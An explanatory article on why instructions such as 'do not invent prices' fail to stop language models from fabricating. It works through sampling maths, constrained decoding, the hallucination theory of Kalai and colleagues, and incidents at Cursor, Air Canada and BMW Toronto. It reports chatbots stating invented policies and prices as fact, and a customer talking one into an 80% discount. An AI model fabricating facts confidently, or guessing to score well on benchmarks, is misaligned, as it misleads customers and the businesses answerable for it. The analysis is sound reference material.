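# Why telling a language model not to invent facts does not reliably stop it, and what reduces fabrication

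## How a language model comes to write a price

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in some words, estimates which words are likely to follow, picks one, and repeats this until it has written a sentence or several pages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many businesses now use them to answer customers. Most of what they write is fluent, but some of it is false and is worded just as confidently as the rest. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

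Businesses that deploy chatbots try to prevent invented prices with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the customer's messages. The prompt may well include a line such as "do not invent prices", but the chatbot sometimes invents one anyway. Explaining why requires some detail about how a language model works, and one example can show most of it.

Suppose a shop that sells water filters has an assistant on its website, and a customer asks what the replacement filter costs. The assistant has no source for the price, which is not on the product page, earlier in the conversation, or in the text used to train the model. The system prompt includes the instruction "do not invent prices". The assistant should reply that the price is not listed, which researchers call an abstention, but it replies that the filter costs £24.

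### From text to probabilities

Software cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. All the tokens in front of the model, including the few that make up "Do not invent prices", form one long sequence called its context. The context holds the system prompt, the customer's question, any documents the shop has attached, and the part of the reply the model has already produced.

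From the context the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much probability goes to the highest-scoring token. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. A program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities.

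Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-support case with four possible next steps, each with a score: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, the lookup has a probability of 64% and the denial about 2%. Halving the temperature raises the lookup to 87%, and doubling it lowers the lookup to 45%, but the ranking of the four steps stays the same. The scores are divided by the temperature, which is impossible at zero, so at that setting most software simply picks the top token every time.

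The model then adds the chosen token to the context and scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. An early token can make many answers unlikely. Once the reply reads "The filter costs £", almost all the probability for the next token is on digits, and the model is much less likely to write "not listed".

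*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in. The word-by-word procedure is therefore not the whole cause, and the paper points out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The filter example gives this analysis a little support, because the problem remains when each answer comes out whole.

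### The filter in numbers

The scores below are invented. Each complete answer counts as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. The temperature is 1, and the instruction adds 0.8 to the score of "not listed".

| Answer | Score | Probability without the instruction | Score with the instruction | Probability with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £19 | 2.0 | 24.5% | 2.0 | 20.8% |
| £24 | 2.5 | 40.5% | 2.5 | 34.2% |
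| £29 | 1.8 | 20.1% | 1.8 | 17.0% |
| "not listed" | 1.5 | 14.9% | 2.3 | 28.0% |

Without an instruction not to make up prices, the assistant abstains about 15% of the time. With the instruction, it abstains about 28% of the time and still makes up a price the other 72%.

The instruction did have an effect, since adding 0.8 to an answer's score multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. Any finite addition likewise multiplies the odds but leaves the other answers with some probability above zero. An abstention rate of 99% would take an addition of about 6.3. An instruction that strong is mathematically possible, but only experiments can show how strong real instructions are, and some of the measured effects are large.

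A longer answer gives the assistant more chances to invent a price. If a customer asks about three unlisted parts and the three draws are independent, the chance that the assistant abstains on all three is about 2%. Real draws are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026), a study of industrial uses at the manufacturer Trane Technologies, warns that a model's errors tend to cluster because one wrong assumption early in a reply carries through the rest.

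Kalai and colleagues give a real example of the same kind. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. His birthday is in the autumn. Three attempts with one model don't show how often this happens, but three different dates are what one would expect from sampling over many candidates when none is much more likely than the others.

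After pretraining, the first stage of training, a model has only learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes in its glossary that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers add that ability in post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of the model's answers steer the training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company aims for its models to follow a chain of command that includes the instructions of developers, and the shop counts as a developer. Post-training therefore gives "do not invent prices" its influence on the scores, though Anthropic's *System prompts* says only that the prompt for its chat app "encourages certain behaviors". Post-training also encourages guessing, because much of the grading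 behind it rewards a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance.

A shop should care about when an instruction raises the score of "not listed", as well as by how much. Suppose the price is on the product page, and its presence raises the score of £24 to 5.5 (another invented number). Without any instruction, the assistant now gives the right price about 93% of the time. If the shop adds an instruction that raises "not listed" by 6.3 whether or not the page has the price, the assistant gives the right price only about 9% of the time and otherwise mostly declines to state it. A real instruction can have a different effect when the price is missing, since the model computes its scores from the instruction and the page together. To be useful, an instruction has to raise "not listed" mainly in those cases, and counting prevented inventions alone would not show whether it does.

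### Instructions and program rules

A shop can also put a rule in the software around the model. Such a rule can make an output impossible, whereas an instruction only changes the probabilities of outputs, because it is just more text in the context.

The standard technique is constrained decoding, in which a separate program checks at each step which tokens would keep the output within the rules. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains that the program returns a list with a one or a zero for each token in the vocabulary, and the software gives every token marked zero a probability of zero before it samples. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they add up to one. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) adds that the rule has no effect where the model already gave the banned tokens no probability.

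OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) compares two ways of getting a model to write correct JSON, a strict text format that lets programs exchange data in named fields. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to follow complicated format specifications, and the model then matched them 93% of the time on the company's benchmark. Adding constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, raised the figure to 100%. The model is now old, and a newer one might do better than 93% with training alone, but the announcement explains that by default a model can still select any token in its vocabulary. Even with constrained decoding, an output that hits its length limit breaks off in the middle, and the model may refuse a request it treats as unsafe.

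The checking program can't block invented prices because it checks only the tokens, and nothing in the characters "£24" marks the price as invented. A rule can require a price to consist of a pound sign and digits, but it can't require the price to be true. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which measures constrained output in small models, describes such errors as "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema is the specification of the format. OpenAI also cautions that the values inside a perfectly formed output can still contain mistakes.

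A careless format rule can increase fabrication. If the shop's software requires a number in the price field, the model can't answer "not listed", and fabrications rise from 72% to 100%. One of OpenAI's examples, which extracts tasks from meeting notes, avoids this by allowing the due-date field to be empty when the notes mention no date.

A different rule would work for the filter, one that allows only prices the shop's catalogue lists for that product. The catalogue has no price for this filter, so the rule removes all three prices and the probability of "not listed" rises to 100%. The rule is only as reliable as the catalogue and the product matching. It is also harder to apply in free conversation, where a model can write "just under twenty-five pounds" and a program that looks for a pound sign will miss it.

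### Why an invented price reads like a real one

The model may reproduce a price from its training text, copy one from the product page in its context, or assemble one that fits the pattern of sentences about prices. In all three cases it draws the tokens from a probability distribution, and the customer sees only the result. In the example, £24 had a probability of 34%, but the sentence would have read the same if the probability had been 99%.

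Nor does pretraining do much to separate true sentences from false ones that resemble them. Freeman and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

For each token $w_t$ of the training text, the penalty is small if the model assigned that token a high probability based on the preceding tokens, and large otherwise. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise notes that the training data consist of fluent language with no labels for true and false. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a model learns it almost perfectly. The price of one filter at one shop follows hardly any pattern, but filter prices in general do. A model that has learned the general pattern is more likely to write £24 than £2,400, which makes the invented price believable. Freeman and colleagues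 observe that made-up content tends to match the conventions of its field and so gets past reviewers who have nothing independent to check it against.

### What counts as an invention

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" covers. OpenAI's explanation defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, compares the output with the model's training data and input instead of the world. If a model's training text stops in September 2023 and someone asks it after the Paris games which Summer Olympics was the latest, the answer "Tokyo" is wrong, but *HalluLens* would not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of the field, includes both incorrect content and content that lacks any reliable grounding.

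Hallucination here means any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This broad sense is practical for a shop, which has to answer for an outdated price as much as for a made-up one. Fabrication is the narrower case in which the model supplies a specific detail, such as a price, that no source available to it contains. An assistant that reads the wrong row of the catalogue and quotes a different filter's price has hallucinated but not fabricated. If it makes up a price of £24, it has fabricated, even if £24 turns out to be right. The fabrication rate is the share of test questions with no available answer to which a model gives a specific answer. In the filter example, it fell from 85% to 72%.

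Test questions with no available answer are of two kinds, and it matters which kind a study used. Some ask for a real fact that the model lacks, such as the price in the filter example or Kalai's birthday. Others have a false premise, meaning they ask about something that does not exist. Bang and colleagues illustrate this with a request to describe Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, which the model answers by describing the store's unique collections. Similarly, a customer in the shop might ask for the price of the copper version of a filter that comes only in plastic. "Not listed" is a poor answer there because it implies that a copper version exists, while a good answer corrects the customer. A false-premise test puts an invented detail like this in the question and counts how often the model accepts or elaborates on it.

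A shop that finds 72% too high can reword its instruction or lower the temperature. It can add self-review, in which the same model checks or revises its answer without new information. It can attach a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, and withhold answers that score low. It can use grounding, which gives the model source material and requires it to base its answer on that material. It can also use separate software to check the answer against the catalogue. Whoever trains the model can also train it to decline to answer.

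## What deployed assistants have invented

Companies have deployed assistants that stated policies, discounts and prices nobody had approved. One of the clearest cases happened in April 2025 at Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a support bot named Sam told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to a single device. Cursor had no such policy. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum for programmers, before co-founder Michael Truell corrected it: "Unfortunately, this is an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot."

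This looks like fabrication in the strict sense. Cursor confirmed that an AI wrote the reply and that the policy did not exist, and its documents are unlikely to have contained a policy it never had. The bot might have garbled a real rule about accounts, but nothing in Truell's correction suggests this. PYMNTS reports nothing about the bot's instructions, so it is unclear whether Cursor had told it not to make up policies.

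### The Air Canada ruling

PYMNTS treats both the Cursor incident and an older Air Canada dispute as cases of a bot making up a policy. The Air Canada dispute is much better documented, but its records are weaker evidence that a language model invented anything.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a chatbot's false answer about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about these fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip.

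Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for C$794.98 and a flight back for C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Nearly three months later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers summarized this, in his own words, as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". He rejected the argument because the chatbot is part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The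 airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

The ruling has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that the ruling is not a court decision, and the airline defended itself poorly. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without producing them, and it offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not examine how the airline had built or instructed it. The decision therefore does not settle whether instructing a chatbot not to invent things would count as reasonable care.

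It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked or what kind of system it was, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many chatbots of that time returned replies that staff had written in advance. If this one did, staff made the mistake about the 90-day rule and the chatbot repeated it.

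### Discounts and offers

A customer can also push an assistant to invent something. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* relays a Reddit post by someone who said he ran a small business in the UK. By his account, a customer talked the chatbot on his site into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and then placed an order of more than £8,000. He wrote that he would lose thousands of pounds on materials alone, and that when he tried to cancel, the customer gave him three days to honour the order or face a small-claims case.

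Nobody has verified the post, and the report doesn't include the chatbot's instructions or the outcome. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because £8,000 could be the full price, in which case the customer owed £1,600, or the discounted price of goods worth £40,000.

The story does fit how a model works. By the time the customer asked for 80%, the context held much text favouring a discount, including the assistant's own offer of 25%. An instruction that works on a customer's first request may no longer work by the tenth, so a shop that tests its assistant only with single questions could miss this failure.

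A chatbot at BMW Toronto, a car dealership, offered a customer a figure that was wrong but probably not made up. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* recounts the case from a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. The customer asked whether the dealership would buy back his 2021 BMW X3, and the chatbot, under the name Quinn, texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. He asked for C$28,500. Quinn answered that this seemed reasonable, that "the team" would consider it, and that they should "lock in today at 3:30". A salesperson then phoned to tell him that Quinn was a chatbot and had made an error, and that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. After CBC got in touch, the dealership agreed to pay the C$27,162.79 first offered.

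The sales manager later gave CBC a different explanation. According to *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026), he said a human employee's miscommunication led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the amount the dealership was willing to pay. The figure supports his explanation, because a model picking a believable price for a used car would almost never match the customer's loan balance to the cent. Quinn must have copied it from somewhere, which makes the offer a hallucination but not a fabrication. The instruction "Do not invent prices" would probably not have prevented it, because the number was already there to copy.

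Quinn's response to the counteroffer is harder to attribute to an employee. The manager said the dealership had never programmed Quinn to negotiate, only to pass on offers that people had made. But Quinn called C$28,500 reasonable and set a time to settle, which goes beyond passing on an offer. The dealership has since decided that only human employees will present such offers.

### Rules and price lists that did not work

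None of these cases shows what instructions the company gave its assistant. Developers who ask for help on OpenAI's forum describe their set-ups in slightly more detail. In *My GPT invents prices and links even though I have clear rules*, a user called guerri describes building a custom version of ChatGPT with written rules and a document of price data, supplied as both ordinary text and JSON. The GPT still sometimes invented prices and links.

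One reply suggested a stricter instruction to use only the data in the document and "not invent new values". Another suggested a lower temperature, but someone pointed out that custom versions of ChatGPT offer no control over it. The post does not quote the rules, so they may already have included what the first reply proposed. It also does not say how often the assistant got prices right, and "sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in five hundred.

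The forum thread *Hallucination / Confabulation ! Issue fixed* shows how easily a developer can misjudge the cause of such a failure. The developer had put GPT-4 chatbots on the TechMeetups website. When a prospective customer asked about costs, the chatbot invented prices and links, though the developer believed it had the full price list. It gave the correct prices after further questions. The developer first thought the model was ignoring its data, but when he checked the messages, he found that the background information, including the prices, had been missing when the model wrote its first response.

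He wrote that the chatbot does not hallucinate when the information is in the context and that his team had tested this, but he gave no figures. His correction still casts doubt on guerri's account, because an uploaded file is not necessarily in the context when the model answers. If the software that searches the file missed the relevant passage, guerri's assistant was in the same position as the filter shop's, with a rule against inventing prices and no price to give. If the right price was in the context and the model wrote another, the fault is different and arguably worse. The developer can tell which happened by reading the exact text the model received.

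### Prices for pages that show none

Many customers ask ChatGPT or a similar service what something costs instead of using the shop's own assistant. These services don't receive the shop's instructions. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes a study of such conversations by BeSeenByAI, which sells services for getting websites cited by AI systems.

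BeSeenByAI audited 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader. About four in ten of these omissions were deliberate, for instance because the seller quotes prices only on a sales call, and the rest were accidental. The company then took 136 websites that showed no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much each brand cost. About 78.5% of the responses stated a price, compared with 96.7% for a group of 50 pages that did show one.

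The assistants were therefore only slightly more likely to hold back a price when the seller had not posted one. They could search the web and find prices elsewhere, so 78.5% is not a fabrication rate. About a third of the answers did not cite the brand's own site, and review and comparison sites made up roughly a quarter of the outside citations. *AI Agents Struggle To Read B2B Pricing, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) covers a test by another company, Siteline, in which an agent running on Claude looked up business products. That agent also often turned to third-party sources when it could not find the prices. An assistant can mislead a customer without inventing a price if it repeats an outdated one from a review site.

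The citations are not much reassurance either. About two thirds of the answers cited the brand's own site. If that percentage and the 78.5% count the same responses, at least 44% of responses stated a price while citing a site that had none. Some of them may have taken the price from other sites they also cited. Even so, a customer who sees the seller's site cited could reasonably conclude that the seller had published the price.

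BeSeenByAI also compared the assistants with each other. Of the sites where it could compare answers, 39.2% got different price figures from different assistants. The researchers checked all 38 of these by hand:

| What the researchers found | Sites |
|---|---|
| Prices for different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
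| Effectively the same figure | 4 |
| An error in the researchers' own data | 1 |

The percentage implies that about 97 sites were comparable, so roughly one in ten had a confirmed wrong number for the right company. Those ten numbers could still have come from an old page. The check would also miss any wrong price that all the assistants agreed on. The assistants disagreed about one-sixth as often where the price was clearly visible, which suggests that a good share of the disagreement came from missing information. The study was run only once, and its sponsor sells help with the problem it found.

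The same article cites a Product.ai study of cases where a correct price did exist. Of 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listed price, and the median error among the rest was $300. These figures do not separate old prices from made-up ones.

A small test shows how hard it is to tell invented prices from correct ones. AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers about 20 business tools with each vendor's pricing page as it stood on the morning of 1 December 2026. For three tools it had no usable copy of the page. Of the other 17 answers, eight included at least one amount that was not on the page, eight included only amounts that were, and one matched the page only in another currency. The company warns that a missing amount is not necessarily wrong. If a vendor charges £120 a year and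 the assistant writes "£10 a month", the answer may be correct even though £10 is not on the page.

### What incidents leave uncounted

The Cursor case shows that deployed assistants do fabricate. In other cases, chatbots' false statements, whatever their cause, cost Air Canada C$812.02 and led BMW Toronto to pay over C$7,000 more than it had intended. Insurers also take the risk seriously. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, launched cover for companies whose customers sue them over an AI product that performs badly.

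Reported cases don't show how often deployed assistants invent facts, because a rate requires a count of all the conversations in which it could have happened. Five invented prices in a month would be a rate of 5% if 100 customers asked a shop's assistant about unlisted items, and 0.05% if 10,000 did. Companies seldom publish that count. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of inventions, because customers complain only if they notice that a price is false. Moffatt had a screenshot and persisted for months, but a customer quoted £24 for a £22 filter will probably just pay.

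Incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors. *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the offer to a chatbot malfunction, but the sales manager blamed an employee's miscommunication. The OECD monitor marks its summary of the case as AI-generated, so a count of malfunctions based on such entries depends partly on how a language model interpreted news stories.

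Incidents are even less useful for judging whether an instruction works. Suppose 10,000 customers ask a shop's assistant for prices the shop does not list, and a strong instruction cuts the fabrication rate from 50% to 1%. The instruction prevents 4,900 invented prices, but those customers have no reason to post about it on Reddit. The 100 customers who still get invented prices may all complain, and each complaint will show an assistant that broke its rule. A useless instruction would lead to the same kind of complaint, only more often.

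The shop could find out by asking its assistant the same questions with and without the instruction and comparing the replies. Some questions should be about listed prices, to check whether the instruction also suppresses correct answers.

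## What statistical theory says about guessing

The shop could measure how often its assistant invents prices by comparing replies. Statistical theory instead uses the training text to estimate how often a model can be expected to get facts of a given kind wrong.

The main result comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. It is the peer-reviewed revision of the 2025 preprint that contains the birthday example. The researchers argue that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. Later training could remove these errors, but most tests of language models reward guessing, so some guessing survives.

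### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof uses the language model as a judge. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them false ones picked at random. The judge has to say of each statement whether it is valid. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to any text. It accepts a statement if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then links the model's mistakes as a writer to its mistakes as a judge:

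$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

On the left, err is the share of the model's own output that is false. The term err$_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of the pile that the model misclassifies. $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of plausible valid statements, so the fraction is small when false plausible statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and how often they appear in its training text.

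The factor of two arises because false statements share half the pile equally, so each makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of it. The model accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging. The model can also misjudge by rejecting true statements. If much of the training text falls below the cut-off and $\delta$ is small, the model must write statements below the cut-off about as often as they appear in the training text. Little of what it writes there can be true, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

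A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text never gave a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the right one. It therefore misjudges the true half of the pile, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

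The proof assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible statements. Real training text contains mistakes, which the authors expect to raise the error rate.

A model can also misjudge statements for reasons other than a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, but a model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word and counted correctly. A better model can fix an error like that, but it can't supply a birthday missing from its training text.

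### Facts that appear once

Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out someone else's. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. They model the correct answer to each question as a random draw, with every possible answer equally likely and no connection between questions.

For arbitrary facts, the error rate to expect after pretraining depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a training text states birthdays 1,000 times:

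| People | Mentions of each | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 celebrities | 25 | 500 |
| 100 local politicians | 3 | 300 |
| 200 private individuals | 1 | 200 |

The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000 statements, or 20%. The share of people who appear only once is higher, at well over half.

Birthdays that appear only once in the training text help predict errors, even though the model may well have memorised them, because they indicate how much the text has missed. If one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 never mention the person it concerns. The next statement anyone writes is in nearly the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns somebody new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. A model that imitates the text faithfully will give birthdays for unfamiliar people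 about as often as the text does, and will get nearly all of them wrong.

The theorem for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is greater than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the table above. With a billion examples and the same singleton rate, the second and third terms together subtract about one percentage point. The model should then err on at least 19% of birthdays, less $\delta$. The paper also proves that a well-calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

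The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a version of this idea without questions or "I don't know" answers. Its example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People often write sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should expect them. But if the model makes one up, that sentence will almost certainly be false. If half of such sentences appear only once, the model should be wrong in about half of the ones it writes.

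Controlled simulations by Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, give the theory some support. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, halved hallucination in some cases but made the models less calibrated. This trade-off is consistent with the theory, in which a larger $\delta$ permits a lower error rate. However, the simulations are far simpler than a commercial chatbot, and few outsiders could count the facts that appear only once in a commercial model's training text.

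The theory also doesn't explain why chatbots cite articles and books that don't exist, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Most real publications appear many times online, in catalogues, on CVs and in other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum rate of fabrication, but there must be another cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can therefore still get a fact wrong even if it appears often in the training text.

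### How far prices fit

Many prices come close to being arbitrary facts. Someone who knew the price of every other filter in the shop couldn't work out this one's price with much confidence. A popular product's price may appear on dozens of comparison sites, but a small shop's price for a replacement part may appear on a single page, or on none in the training text.

A model can rule out most prices, which it can't do with birthdays. Suppose only ten prices are plausible for the filter, all equally likely. A guess is then right one time in ten, compared with one in 365 for a birthday. The second term of the formula becomes 2/9, or 22%, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. The theorem no longer guarantees any errors, even though guesses would still be wrong nine times in ten.

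Some prices follow from a rule and so aren't arbitrary. If one filter costs £24, three cost £72 unless there is a discount. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts of this kind.

A price newer than the training data is a harder case. The theorems assume that people ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text covers. If the shop changes all its prices after the model's training ends, the training text contains none of the new ones, whatever the singleton rate was. The old prices also make an outdated answer look well established. If fifty pages in the training text gave the filter's price as £22, an instruction to abstain when unsure wouldn't help much, because nothing in the old text makes £22 look doubtful.

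The theory explains least when the shop gives the model a price list. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument for why a model must invent facts that a supplied document lacks, since software could compare the output with the document and discard whatever doesn't match. They note that models still invent such facts, even when told to use only the document. If guerri's custom ChatGPT had the price file in its context when it made up prices, these theorems don't explain why it did so.

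### Whether the errors are inevitable

Because both theorems subtract $\delta$, a model can avoid the errors they would otherwise require by departing from its training text. Suppose that when someone asks for an obscure person's birthday, the training text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Its $\delta$ is 0.9, because it gives that reply 100% of the time instead of 10%. When used as a judge, it rejects the correct date, which makes up 45% of the pile, so the first term of the bound is also 0.9. The bound is then just below zero, so it no longer requires any errors.

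Pretraining tends to shrink $\delta$, because when $\delta$ is large, the model can reduce its training loss by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. Post-training does not tend to shrink $\delta$ in this way, and models are often less calibrated after it.

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Others, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, had argued that it is inevitable for language models in general. Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a system that answers using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

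The counterexample settles the narrow point, but it would make a very poor chatbot. It doesn't show how many useful answers a good chatbot would lose if it were made as safe.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination if the model keeps making statements that its training text did not contain. They call the probability of such statements innovation. Hallucination requires innovation, and they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate. More training data alone doesn't prevent this, although one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds had left open the possibility that it might.

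The proof assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava take this strong assumption from the earlier theorem. It implies that a sum the model has never seen is no more likely to be true than a birthday it has never seen. Their setting also has no changing questions or supplied documents, so it can't represent an assistant that reads a new price from a product page. However, the assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts without a source. For those facts, the model is safest when it sticks to what it has seen, which can include people saying "I don't know".

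*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines the downside of demanding fewer errors in a more abstract setting, where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new valid strings. Earlier work required the algorithm to stop making errors eventually. The new paper limits only how often it makes them, and proves that a higher permitted rate makes more collections of languages possible to generate. This is another case in which tolerating errors widens what can be generated, though the result is purely mathematical and gives no figure for chatbots.

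### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training, even though they can abstain, because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so these choices favor models that guess.

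Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The company's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite being wrong nearly four times as often. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained more. When each question included a statement that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

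The paper also describes a February 2026 test of a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Correct with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
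| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut errors by between one-third and about two-thirds, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would have ranked all four models lower for using it. If the scoring had also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard would have raised all four models' scores.

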